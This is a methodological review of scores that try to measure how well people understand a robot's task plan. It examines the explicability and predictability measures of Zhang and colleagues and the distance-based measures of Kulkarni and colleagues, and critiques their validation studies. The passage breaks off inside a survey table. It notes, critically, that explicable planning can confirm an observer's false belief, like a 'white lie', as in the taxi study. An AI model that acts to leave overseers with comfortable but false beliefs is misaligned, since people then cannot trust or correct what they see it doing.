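# Measuring how well observers understand a robot's plan, with and without asking them

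## Plans, observers and what a measure of understanding must show

A robot with planning software takes a goal from a person and works out which actions will achieve it. People nearby see only the actions, which can look strange even when the plan is good. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may well be the easiest option, but a person who doesn't know about that trouble will see no reason for it.

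Researchers have responded with scores, which are numbers calculated from a plan and meant to indicate how easily someone watching will understand it. A robot could use such a score to choose the blinds over the bulbs. It is unclear whether anyone can measure how well people understand a plan without asking them to interpret it. It is also unclear whether explicability, the best known of these scores, captures how people interpret a plan, as Zhang and colleagues claimed when they introduced it. The answers depend on what counts as understanding and on when people are asked.

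### The robot's model and the observer's

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a planning task in five parts: the facts about the world that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the robot from the starting state to one in which the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan that reaches the goal has a lower cost. The goal usually fixes only a few facts. For example, a plan that destroys the light bulbs can achieve the goal "the room is dark", because that goal doesn't specify the condition of the bulbs.

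The five ingredients together make up a model, and the robot plans with its own. The observer, who watches the robot or looks over its plan, has beliefs about the robot's abilities, costs and goals that amount to a second model. The two models can favor different plans even when the calculations in both are correct. Suppose that reaching the light switch costs the robot 10, pressing it costs 1, and breaking a bulb within reach costs 4. In the robot's model, breaking the bulb has the lower cost, 4 against 11. The observer believes that reaching the switch costs only 1, so in the observer's model using the switch has the lower cost, 2 against 4.

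The robot's model and the observer's model can differ in more than cost. *Explicability?*, a survey of research on interpretable agent behaviour by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), also lists beliefs about the current state, goals, capabilities and the observer's own computational ability. A person with a perfectly accurate model of the robot may still fail to find the plan that its software found. The robot cannot simply plan with the observer's model, because that model may contain plans the robot cannot carry out, or can carry out only at great cost. Software that aims at comprehensible plans therefore has to work with both models, although the observer's is in a person's head and Zhang and colleagues call it inherently hidden and difficult to convey.

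### Explicable, legible, predictable

The survey distinguishes three properties. Explicability is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal. Legibility is how much the actions seen so far narrow down the robot's possible goals. Predictability is how much they narrow down what the robot will do next.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) uses an office robot to show how the three differ. The robot can move down, left or right on a grid, but it can never enter the same cell twice. It is delivering coffee. A floor manager watching it believes that it is probably delivering either coffee or mail.

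Suppose the robot sets off along a path that would be an efficient start to either delivery. The path is explicable, because the manager finds nothing odd in it, but it is not legible, because it fits both errands. A second path that is just as efficient but suits only the coffee delivery is both explicable and legible. On a third path, the robot makes a detour that leaves only one route open under the movement rules, whichever errand it is on. This path is predictable, because the manager can now work out every remaining move, but it is inefficient for either delivery and doesn't show which one the robot is making.

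All three properties come in degrees. One simple version of predictability, in the 2024 book, is a score inversely proportional to the number of ways the plan could still continue. A start with one possible continuation scores four times as high as a start with four.

The terms are less settled than these definitions suggest. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, note "subtle yet relevant differences" between them, and authors also define them differently. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that legible and predictable motion are different and often conflict. Its example, developed further in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), is a robot hand reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. An observer who knows the target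 would expect a straight reach. A reach that bows away from the other object reveals the target sooner but looks less natural. Both papers call the straight reach "predictable" because it matches what the observer expects, which the survey calls "explicable". *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) keeps this older use of "predictable". In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), a plan is also called predictable if an observer can infer the rest of it from its beginning.

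Zhang and colleagues call a plan predictable when an observer can easily say which task comes next. They compare this kind of predictability to legibility in motion planning.

| | Plan fits what the observer expects | Beginning gives away what follows | Actions give away the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | explicable | predictable | legible |
| Dragan and Srinivasa | predictable | no separate term | legible |
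| Pagliarani and colleagues | predictable | no separate term | legible |
| Zhang and colleagues | explicable, judged by whether people can name the task each action serves | predictable | does not arise, since the observer knows the goal |

"Legible" has the most consistent meaning of the three words, although Dragan and Srinivasa mention one definition that requires motion both to express intent and to match expectation. When a score is named after either of the other two, the name is a poor guide to what the score measures, and it is safer to check how it is calculated.

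### Four things that pass for understanding

Someone who "understands" a robot's plan may find it unsurprising, have some interpretation of it, have the correct interpretation, or be able to act on it. These often occur together, so it is easy to measure one and report another.

An observer can find a plan unsurprising and still be wrong about it. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that explicable planning matters most when the robot's real model is not among those the observer considers. A robot that then behaves as the observer expects confirms a false belief, which they compare to telling a white lie. The observer is not puzzled and could explain the plan fluently, but the explanation would be false. Observers cannot detect this error themselves, because true and false conclusions look the same to them.

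An observer can also be surprised by a plan and still interpret it correctly. A person who sees the first bulb break may be startled and then realise that the robot is darkening the room. Chakraborti and colleagues make a related objection to Zhang and colleagues' score, arguing that an observer may be able to attach a task to each action without having expected the plan.

Being able to act on a plan is a separate ability, because it also depends on timing. Pagliarani and colleagues mention an assistive arm whose motion does not reveal whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. A person who works this out only once the cup is on the table has the right interpretation but has missed the moment to reach for it. Conversely, the floor manager in the office can keep clear of the robot's route after the detour without knowing what the robot is delivering.

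Some authors use one of these senses to cover all of them. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) defines interpretable behaviour as behaviour that the user expects, which makes a white lie interpretable.

Liking a plan is different from understanding it, but can easily affect measurements of understanding. The survey contrasts preference with expectation using the example of a robot that might vacuum while elderly residents sleep. A person asked to rate this behaviour may mean "I don't want that" or "I don't expect that". The light-bulb case also mixes liking with understanding a little. Zhang and colleagues call the blinds and the switch "far more desirable", but a householder might understand the broken bulbs perfectly well and still object to them.

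### Proxy, criterion, reliability, validity

Nobody can observe understanding directly. The same is true of socioeconomic status, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses as an example. A researcher may instead record income as a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one the researcher wants to know. This assumes a relationship between income and status, and it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. A score calculated from a robot's plan is likewise a proxy for people's understanding, and must also leave things out.

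To check a proxy, a researcher needs a criterion, meaning independent evidence of what the proxy is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of AI systems, describes criterion validity as whether a score correlates with such evidence. For a robot's plan, the criterion might be observers' answers about what the robot is trying to do, compared with its actual goal, or their predictions of its next action, compared with what it then does. A questionnaire about surprise could also serve as a criterion, but it would be a poor one for the claim that people know the robot's goal.

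Reliability is whether a measure gives similar results across items, raters or occasions. It is easy to mistake for accuracy. *To be FAIR or RIGHT?* (2026) gives the example of a survey that forces participants to answer in a certain way, which makes its results highly repeatable but uninformative about the participants. Many calculated scores are consistent only because the calculation always gives the same number for the same plan and settings, so their consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. Repeating a measurement also doesn't remove systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach note that averaging many readings from an unbiased ruler gives a result close to a person's true height, whereas the heights people report on dating websites may all be biased in the same direction.

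Poor reliability limits what a validation study can show. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A measure with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfect criterion. Noise in the criterion also lowers the correlation, so if observers give inconsistent answers about what a robot is doing, even a good score will correlate only weakly with those answers.

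Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is named for. It applies to each interpretation separately, so the same score can be good evidence that a plan will not startle people and weak evidence that they know its purpose. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) argues that validation requires empirical evidence. A researcher is free to define explicability as closeness to an expected plan, but testing is needed to find out whether people understand the plans that score well.

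### When people are asked

Researchers can question people when they build the observer's model, when they calibrate the score, when they test it, and each time a robot uses it. A score described as "without asking" may involve no questions when a robot uses it, even if researchers questioned people at the earlier stages.

There are ways to build an observer model without asking people questions. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that the earlier work it discusses on legible motion used observer models hand-written by engineers, and proposes learning the model instead. For simple movement, an assumption may be enough, because people can reasonably expect a robot to prefer short paths. According to the survey, this is less safe for tasks made up of many different actions, where expectations vary widely from person to person. As a middle course, Pagliarani and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations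 of how people would do the task themselves, together with the corrections they make when a robot does it. This provides evidence of what people expect without requiring them to interpret a plan.

Calibration turns the model's output into a usable score. It sets, for example, how sharply the score falls as a plan becomes less efficient, or how much more the first steps count than the last. Researchers can fit these settings to human judgements or just choose them.

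At the testing stage, researchers compare the finished score with a criterion. Pagliarani and colleagues say that even models fitted to demonstrations and corrections "remain proxies". They call for testing these models under conditions not used in the fitting, against people's reports of surprise and predictability and against behaviour such as how often people intervene.

Asking observers is hardest while the robot is operating. The software needs the score before the robot acts, when the observer has nothing yet to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' planner also scores every candidate next state as it searches, so a human judge would have to rate many unfinished plans, most of which the robot will never carry out. Questions also take up the attention that a comprehensible plan is supposed to save. Zhang and colleagues have in mind settings such as a factory where people work on their own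 tasks beside the robot, and stopping to rate its behaviour would interrupt that work. Asking can also change the answer, since it may prompt the worker to look for a purpose in movements they would otherwise not have noticed.

Two scores can therefore both be computed without asking observers anything, yet differ greatly in how much they depend on human judgement. Zhang and colleagues collect human judgements to build their score and collect more to test it. Persiani and Hellström calculate legibility from a planning model and a list of possible goals, choose the settings themselves, and leave the comparison with human judgement to future work, so observers contribute to none of the four stages.

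## Scoring a plan by whether people can say what each action is for

Zhang and colleagues based their explicability score on the assumption that observers understand a robot's plan by attaching tasks to its actions. They drew on psychological studies of how people identify actions and attribute goals. For example, a robot that reaches out, closes its gripper and lifts a cup has performed several actions, but someone watching probably sees a single task, picking up the cup. The more easily observers can attach tasks to a plan's actions, the more explicable the plan is.

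This is also why they score tasks rather than movements. If a robot carried a cup across a room and later carried a knife along the same path, an observer would interpret the two trips very differently.

Ideally, the robot would choose the plan with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + α × distance between the plan and the one the observer expects

where α sets how much a mismatch matters compared with the cost. The difficulty is that the expected plan comes from the observer's model, which the robot cannot inspect. Some researchers estimate that model and calculate the distance directly. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the distance depends only on the labels the observer would give to the robot's own plan. If the robot can predict those labels, it never has to work out what the observer was expecting. Sreedharan and colleagues, who all worked on the original method, call this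 "model-free" explicable planning, because a simple labelling function takes the place of a full model of the observer's beliefs.

The substitution leaves the score open to Chakraborti and colleagues' objection, because a plan can be far from the expected one and still receive a label for every action.

### From labels to two scores

The method starts with a list of tasks for the setting. The observer gives each action a label, which may contain one task, several tasks or none, so a list of three tasks allows eight different labels. An empty label means that the observer cannot say what the action is for. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed at most one task per action, which they found more convenient for participants. The explicability score is then

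number of actions with a non-empty label ÷ number of actions

and runs from 0 to 1.

The example is a rover on a small grid. The observer knows the rover's goal, which is to put a resource in a storage area and observe two marked locations. As the plan unfolds, the observer labels each action using three tasks: collect, store and observe. The observer has seen only the actions up to that point. At each step the observer also names the task that should come next, which is needed to calculate the predictability score.

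| Step | What the rover does | Current task | Task expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | start | collect |
| 1 | Moves to a resource | collect | store |
| 2 | Loads the resource | collect | store |
| 3 | Moves on, but not to the storage area | observe | store |
| 4 | Moves back to where it was | none | none |

The third action surprises the observer, who was expecting the rover to store the resource. The rover could still be on its way to observe a marked location nearby, so the action gets a label. The fourth action reverses the third for no apparent reason and gets no label. Three of the four actions have labels, so this part of the plan has an explicability of 0.75.

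The predictability score also counts the starting point. A step counts if it has exactly one current task and the observer's guess about the next task matches the next different label in the sequence. Only the start qualifies here, because the observer expected "collect" and "collect" followed. At steps 1 and 2 the observer expected "store", but "observe" came next. Step 3 fails because an action without a label follows it, and step 4 fails because it has no current task. Predictability is therefore 1/5, or 0.2, for a sequence whose explicability is 0.75. A step can also count if the observer leaves the next task blank from that step to the end of the plan. This is reasonable when no tasks remain, but a blank can also mean that the observer does not know what comes next.

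Neither calculation checks whether the observer is right. At step 3 the observer decided that the rover was on its way to observe something, but it turned back without doing so. That wrong label added as much to the explicability score as each of the two correct ones. If the observer had labelled all three actions "store", the score would still have been 3/4. Predictability compares the observer's guesses only with the same observer's later labels, so someone who misread the whole plan in a consistent way could give it full marks on both scores.

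The score also weights every action equally. A plan of 20 actions with one that baffles the observer scores 0.95, whether that action is a harmless detour or smashing a light bulb. Zhang and colleagues consider whether a planner might raise the score by adding unnecessary actions. Adding four labelled actions to the rover's four would raise it from 3/4 to 7/8. They think this is unlikely to work, because people judge an action in context and would not keep assigning tasks to pointless steps. Their argument depends on observers noticing that the steps are pointless.

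### Predicting the labels

The score would be of little use to a robot that had to ask for labels, so Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns labels to a sequence, to predict the labels. The model uses the description of each action and the facts that hold after it. For the rover's first move, these inputs include the action "navigate" and the positions of the rover, the two resources and the storage area.

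For each possible sequence of labels, the model multiplies several factors together. Some factors reflect how well a label fits the action and its surroundings, and others reflect how well it follows the previous label. A sequence's probability is its product divided by the sum of the products for all sequences. If only two sequences were possible, with products of 12 and 3, the first would have a probability of 12/15, or 0.8. Training adjusts the factors to make the labels in the training examples more probable. For a new plan, the software predicts the labels and calculates the share that are not empty.

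The researchers used the simplest form of this model, which directly connects only neighbouring labels. They acknowledge that it captures little of a plan's history, but found it sufficient for their tests because the facts about the current state carry some of the same information. An earlier version of the work, *Plan Explainability and Predictability for Cobots* (Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati, 2015), also proposed inputs describing how the robot moves and how close it is to people. For example, a robot crossing a river might seem to be swimming or pedalling, depending on its motion. Sensors provide much of this information while the robot is acting, so a planner would have to estimate it in advance. The tests used only the actions and the facts about the state.

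A robot can generate several plans of acceptable cost and pick the one with the best predicted score. Alternatively, the planner can calculate the score while building a plan. For each possible next step, it sketches the rest of the plan using a simplified version of the problem, predicts labels for the whole sequence, and combines the resulting score with the estimated cost. The second method is more efficient, although the robot may not be able to carry out the sketched part.

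Both uses require people to first draw up the list of tasks and label the training plans. The list also has to suit the setting in which the robot uses the score.

### A test with a rule in place of people

In the first test, Zhang and colleagues used a rule they had written in place of human observers and examined whether the model could learn to label plans as the rule did. They placed a simulated rover on a 4 × 4 grid with up to three resources, three storage areas and three locations to observe. The rover also had to visit extra locations that the observer didn't know about. These hidden goals caused detours, and adding more of them widened the gap between the robot's model and the observer's.

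After each action, the rule requires a new plan to achieve the public goal from the rover's current state. If this plan is no shorter than the one before the action, the action gets an empty label. If it is shorter, the rule labels the action with a task, chosen according to the nearest targets, whether the rover is carrying anything and whether the action brought it closer. If two targets tie, the label is also empty.

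The researchers trained the model on 1,000 samples with one to three hidden goals each. They then tested it on 100 samples at each of six difficulty levels, with the maximum number of hidden goals rising from one to six. They compared the predicted scores with those calculated from the rule's labels. The ratio of the two scores was generally between 50% and 150%, and it changed little as the detours increased.

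That is a wide range. If a plan's true explicability is 0.6, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.3, which would mean a largely baffling plan, to 0.9, which would mean an almost transparent one. Even a ratio of 100% doesn't show that the predicted labels are correct. Suppose the rule leaves only the fourth of four actions unlabelled, and the model leaves only the first unlabelled. Both scores are 3/4, but the model is wrong about two of the four actions.

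In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 samples to 1,900 and saw little improvement. They took this as a sign that the method needs relatively little data. It could equally be a sign that the simple model had reached its limit, and they expected more general models to do better.

A score with large errors can still be useful for choosing between plans. In the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues gave the software 20 candidate plans for each public goal and had it choose the one with the highest predicted score. According to the rule's labels, its choices were more explicable than random ones at every level of difficulty except the easiest. For predictability, the difference was statistically significant at only three of the six levels. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, and the 20 candidates served different hidden goals, whereas a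 real robot with one hidden goal could choose only among plans that achieve it.

The researchers also built the scores into the FastForward planner and compared it with the ordinary version on problems where the ordinary version's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85. In the six trials where the planner took predictability into account, both scores improved significantly. They put the added cost at about 10%, but the average plan lengths they report imply increases of 0.4% to 11.6% in individual trials and 6.5% across all six.

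These results concern the learning method and the planner, and provide no evidence about people, since an observer who followed the rule would have to work out the shortest remaining plan after every action. The rule also largely avoids the problem of the wrong label because it labels only actions that bring the public goal closer, whereas human observers can label an action that achieves nothing.

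### Thirteen people and a tower of blocks

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues recruited 13 people on campus to judge the plans of a physical robot. The participants knew that the robot's goal was to build a tower from blocks on a table. Some blocks were heavy and harder for the robot to pick up. The robot could identify these from markers, but all the blocks looked alike to the participants. A plan that avoided lifting a heavy block could therefore seem needlessly long to them. In one problem, the robot's optimal plan was to leave a heavy block where it was and build on top of it with two light ones. The plan designed to be more explicable involved moving the heavy block.

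The training set came from 23 problems, all with towers three blocks high. The plans and labels were made by hand, but the researchers do not say who assigned the labels. The most efficient plan was also the most explicable in all but four problems. Swapping the block names turned the 23 plans into about 15,000 training samples, which kept the model from relying on particular names but added no human judgement.

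The researchers then prepared eight test problems with towers of three to five blocks, chosen because their plans were likely to be inexplicable. For each problem, they recorded the robot carrying out two plans, one from a planner guided only by cost and one from a planner guided by the learned explicability score. Every participant labelled both plans for all eight problems, giving 208 labelled plans in total. After labelling each plan, participants rated how comprehensible it was overall, from 1 to 10.

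| | Planner guided by the learned score | Planner considering only cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average explicability, from participants' labels | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Average overall rating, out of 10 | 9.65 | 6.92 |
| Cronbach's alpha for the two judgements | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Both differences between the planners were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Zhang and colleagues concluded that their measure "does capture the human's interpretation of the robot plans". Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from the same experiment in an earlier workshop paper, *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*.

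### Whether the measure captures interpretation

The results support part of this conclusion. Participants judged both individual actions and the plan as a whole, and the two kinds of judgement broadly agreed. They might not have, since a single bizarre action could have ruined someone's impression of an otherwise sensible plan. The learned score also led the planner to plans that people found more comprehensible, in a set of problems that included taller towers than the three-block ones it was trained on.

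The score can be calculated from labels that a person has given to a plan or from labels that the model predicts. A robot would use the score from predicted labels, but the averages of 0.98 and 0.78 and the values of alpha are all based on the participants' own labels. These results show how one human judgement relates to another, but they don't show that a robot can do without human judgements.

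Zhang and colleagues say that one aim of the experiment was to compare the predicted labels with the participants' labels, but neither the conference paper nor the workshop paper gives a figure for their agreement. Both papers report that "the labeling process" gave a task to 97.3% of actions from the guided planner and 77.8% from the other, without specifying whose labels these were. These percentages may describe the participants' labels again, counted over all actions instead of averaged over plans. If they describe the model's predictions, they are close to the human averages, but the model and the participants could still have disagreed about which actions were puzzling. The experiment produced all the data needed to compare the labels action by action.

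Cronbach's alpha cannot fill this gap, because it measures how far a set of items vary together. Researchers normally use it to check whether the questions in a questionnaire give consistent results. For k items, the formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of their total)

Suppose the two items were the explicability score and the overall rating, each standardised to a variance of 1, with a correlation of r between them. The variance of their total is then 2 + 2r, so the formula gives α = 2r/(1 + r), or r = α/(2 − α). An alpha of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, and an alpha of 0.67 to one of about 0.50.

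These correlations are reconstructed, because Zhang and colleagues say only that they calculated alpha after normalising the participants' ratings. If they put the two judgements on the same scale without making their variances equal, the correlations could be higher. The reconstructed relationship is moderate, and it is weaker for the planner that considered only cost, whose plans contained most of the puzzling actions. For those plans, the explicability score would account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

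Some of the agreement may come from the procedure, because each participant labelled a plan and then immediately rated it. Someone who had just marked several actions as unexplained would have had an obvious reason to give a low rating, and someone generous with labels might also have been generous with ratings. Having different groups label and rate the plans would have removed both influences.

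The choice of labels limits the conclusion further. The only task label available was "building tower", the goal participants already knew, so labelling an action meant deciding whether it seemed to help build the tower. Because participants did not choose between different purposes, the experiment could not test whether people identify the right one. Participants were also not asked why the robot left certain blocks alone. They did not know that some blocks were heavy, and they could label every action and give the plan a 10 without finding out.

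It is also unclear how much the learned score contributed to the guided planner's success. The participants could not tell heavy blocks from light ones, so they may have expected the robot to build each tower in the shortest way. A planner that treated all the blocks as equally heavy might have found the same plans without human labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a planner, so their experiment shows that the guided planner did better than one that did not account for observers, but not that learning from human labels was necessary.

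The experiment also left out predictability. Zhang and colleagues had too few participants to test both scores, and they expected their conclusions to carry over because the two are "correlated by definition". A plan cannot be highly predictable unless most of its actions have labels, but it can have those labels and still score low on predictability. The rover's sequence, for example, has labels for three out of four actions and a predictability of only 0.2.

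The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that people tend to rate a plan as comprehensible when they can see how most of its actions contribute to a goal they already know. The claim about interpretation goes too far even for the scores based on people's own labels. An interpretation consists of what the observer thinks each action is for, but the calculation uses only whether the observer thought of a purpose.

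### When the observer is also a teammate

*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, 2018) extended the score to people who work with the robot. In a simulated building after a disaster, a person at a command centre has the old floor plan and tells the robot which marked location to visit next. The robot chooses its own route, but damage that the person cannot see may block the shortest one. A detour can then look senseless to the person, who may watch the robot more closely or change the instruction. The team's plan therefore includes the person's actions as well as the robot's, and the robot must replan whenever the person does something unexpected.

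The researchers simplified the labelling so that nobody had to name a task. During training, the system asked the person after each robot action whether it made sense, and labelled the action explicable if they said yes and inexplicable if they said no. This question is quick to answer, but it moves further from the original assumption. A yes may mean that the person knows what the action is for, that they expected it, or merely that nothing seemed wrong.

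The researchers collected 34 records of plans for training, prepared 16 training problems and four test problems, and again multiplied the training data by exchanging names. They then compared three sets of plans for the test problems. Plans from their own planner scored 0.820, plans from the ordinary FastForward planner scored 0.672, and plans produced when people worked with a robot using the ordinary planner scored 0.811. They expected the last set to be fairly explicable because people adapt when a robot surprises them.

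Zakershahrak and colleagues do not say where the labels behind these final scores came from. They describe asking people only during training, and say the effect on actual teamwork still needs to be evaluated with human subjects. The trained model may therefore have supplied the labels. If it did, the comparison is circular for their own planner, because the planner searches for plans that the model labels favourably and the same model then scores them. A high score would show that the search worked, but not that anyone found the plans easier to understand.

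The results are also less clear-cut than the overall figures suggest. The two planners tied on two of the four test problems, at 1.0 and 0.8. On the other two, the new planner scored 0.714 against 0.56 and 0.757 against 0.629. The researchers automatically counted every human action as explicable, a choice they admit is open to dispute. Under this rule, a plan in which six of the robot's ten actions make sense would score 0.6, but adding ten instructions from the person would raise the score to 0.8 without making the robot any easier to follow.

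Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the similar scores of their planner and the human teams as evidence that the planner's plans are closer to what people expect. Similar scores do not establish this, since two completely different plans can have the same share of explicable actions. A shorter paper with the same title, *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak and Zhang, 2019), reports the same figures and no new test with people.

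### Understanding that comes later, or comes out wrong

The original method records what an observer thinks at the moment of each action, but people often change their minds later. In *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, Gong and Zhang describe a household robot that first goes to a locker in the living room when someone asks it to make coffee. The trip makes no sense to that person until the robot comes back with the coffee maker. If this was the only puzzling action in a plan of five, the plan's explicability would be 4/5 if the person labelled each action as it happened and 5/5 if they labelled them all afterwards. Both scores are accurate, but the first matters if confusion might make the person interrupt the robot, and the second if the person only needs to know afterwards what the robot did.

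To represent how a person might revise earlier labels, Gong and Zhang used a version of the conditional random field that also connects labels far apart in the sequence. They then used its predictions to decide when the robot should say something like "I will do this in order to make coffee". They produced the training labels with their own rule for how a person would interpret the robot, including which labels the person would later revise.

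Gong and Zhang tested the announcements online with two groups of 20 people. Each person went through 16 scenarios and marked any action that seemed questionable. The plans contained an average of 1.75 deliberately inserted random actions. Participants marked an average of 3.03 actions per plan without announcements and 2.48 with them. If participants caught all the random actions, the announcements reduced the number of legitimate actions they questioned from 1.28 per plan to 0.73. This suggests that the announcements came at useful moments. However, Gong and Zhang did not compare the predicted labels with the actions that participants marked, although their data would have allowed it.

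None of these studies tested whether observers had correctly understood the robot's reasons. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, came closer by asking a question with a right answer. Their 60 participants followed the schedule of a taxi that had to collect four of eight possible guests. The more distant guests paid twice as much. Participants learned that it was early morning, which led them to expect light traffic, but the traffic was heavy and the taxi's planner had this information. After each step, the researchers asked them what they believed about the traffic.

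Hanni and Zhang instead calculated explicability from the probability that each action belongs to a plan the observer might have in mind. Their model also allows the observer's beliefs to change along the way, and the participants' beliefs did change. Each group of 20 participants saw one of three taxi schedules. The schedule with the highest explicability, 0.161, sent the taxi to all four distant guests. People would expect this in light traffic, and the participants who saw it falsely believed that the traffic was light. It also had the lowest payoff, −2.4. Another schedule, with a slightly lower explicability of 0.143, switched to nearby guests after the first trip. Its payoff was 4.2, and the participants who saw it correctly concluded that the traffic was heavy.

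## Scoring a plan by its distance from what the observer expects

Zhang and colleagues predicted how the observer would label the robot's actions, so they didn't have to work out what the observer expected. Some of the same researchers then estimated those expectations directly. In *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) wrote down an approximate version of the observer's model, used planning software to find the best plans under that model, and measured how far the robot's plan was from them. They later expanded the paper with new studies, and Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2019) summarized the expanded version in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*.

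A labelling model can predict that a robot's fourth action will puzzle people. Software that represents the expected plan explicitly can also identify what people thought the robot would do instead, but someone has to supply the beliefs behind that expectation.

The method has five steps:

1. Build a planning model of what observers believe about the robot.
2. Generate the plans that are optimal in that model. These are the expected plans.
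3. Find the expected plan closest to the robot's plan.
4. Calculate three distances between those two plans.
5. Convert the three distances into one predicted score, using a regression fitted to scores that people have given.

Kulkarni and colleagues call the result the "explicability distance", although a higher value means a more explicable plan.

The second step assumes that observers plan perfectly given their beliefs. The third is a guess, because a model can have several optimal plans and nobody knows which one a given observer has in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues call the closest plan a "stand-in" for the unknown one, but using it can underestimate how far the robot's plan is from what the observer expects. Suppose there are two equally short routes around a table and the observer expects the robot to go left. A robot that goes right still has a distance of zero, because going right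 is also optimal in the observer's model.

### Three ways to compare two plans

In the formulas below, R is the robot's plan and H is the closest expected plan. All three distances run from 0 to 1.

The action distance is the share of distinct actions that appear in only one of the plans:

δA = 1 − |A(R) ∩ A(H)| ÷ |A(R) ∪ A(H)|

Here A(R) is the set of actions in the robot's plan, ∩ picks out what two sets share, ∪ combines them, and the vertical bars count the members.

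The causal-link distance makes the same calculation for links between actions. A link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact:

δC = 1 − |C(R) ∩ C(H)| ÷ |C(R) ∪ C(H)|

The state-sequence distance compares the facts that hold after each step. If step k leaves the robot's plan in state r and the expected plan in state h, the mismatch at that step is

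d(k) = 1 − |r ∩ h| ÷ |r ∪ h|

For a longer plan of n steps and a shorter one of m steps, the distance is

δS = [d(1) + … + d(m) + (n − m)] ÷ n

so every surplus step counts as a complete mismatch.

Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the distances with a robot crossing a grid from cell (1, 1) to cell (5, 4). The observer expects four moves, through (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Some cells have glass floors, whose reflections make them harder for the robot to cross, so it makes six moves instead, through (2, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 4). The plans share three of seven distinct actions, giving δA = 4/7, and one of seven links, giving δC = 6/7. The state comparison leaves out the goal cell. The first pair of states matches, the next two pairs don't, and the robot's plan has two states left over, so δS = 4/5. Both routes pass through (4, 4), but at different steps, so it doesn't count as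 a match.

### Signalling after the lane change

The distances can differ greatly for the same pair of plans. Suppose an observer expects a car to switch on its left indicator and then change lanes in three sideways moves, but the car makes the moves first and signals afterwards. Both plans contain the same four actions, so the action distance is 0. But Kulkarni and colleagues use the late signal as an example of an inexplicable action, and all 20 drivers in their survey said that a car must signal before changing lanes.

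The causal-link distance can reflect the order of the actions, but only if that order matters in the observer's model. Each sideways move makes the next one possible, so both plans contain two links between moves. If the model allows a lane change without a signal, no link involves the indicator and the distance is again 0. If the model makes a lit indicator a precondition of the first move, the expected plan has a third link, from the indicator to that move. The car signals too late to create this link, so the plans share two links out of three, and δC = 1/3.

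The state-sequence distance registers the order in either case. This table describes each state by the car's position and, if the indicator is on, by that fact too:

| After step | Expected plan | Car's plan | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right lane, indicator on | one-third across | 1 |
| 2 | one-third across, indicator on | two-thirds across | 1 |
| 3 | two-thirds across, indicator on | left lane | 1 |
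| 4 | left lane, indicator on | left lane, indicator on | 0 |

The distance is 0.75, but this depends on how many facts the modeller includes in each state. If each state also contained eight facts that never change, such as the positions of parked cars, the first three mismatches would each fall from 1 to 3/11 and the distance would fall to about 0.20, even though the car behaved exactly as before. A regression can compensate for this in the setting where researchers fitted it, but may go wrong in a setting where states contain more or fewer facts.

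The late signal also complicates the search for a good plan. If people object only to the signal, the share of explicable actions is 3/3 after the sideways moves and 3/4 at the end. A plan's score can therefore fall or rise as actions are added, so the planner keeps searching after it finds a first plan. It examines every loop-free plan under a cost limit and returns the one with the highest predicted score.

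### An observer built from a survey

For their main study, Kulkarni and colleagues modelled a simulated car and generated 40 plans for 16 problems, some sensible and some odd. Nineteen licensed drivers judged eight plans each and a twentieth judged seven, giving 159 samples, or about four per plan. The drivers marked each action 1 if it was explicable and 0 if it was not, and the plan's score was the average. The regression is trained to predict this share of acceptable actions, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues calculated from task labels.

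The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave.

| Behaviour of the car | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the centre of its lane unless changing lanes | 16 | 4 |
| Signals automatically before changing lanes | 20 | 0 |
| Signals automatically when it starts to swerve from the centre | 9 | 11 |
| Signals automatically when turning at a four-way stop | 18 | 2 |
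| Slows down when it swerves from the centre | 15 | 5 |
| Slows down for an obstacle ahead | 17 | 3 |
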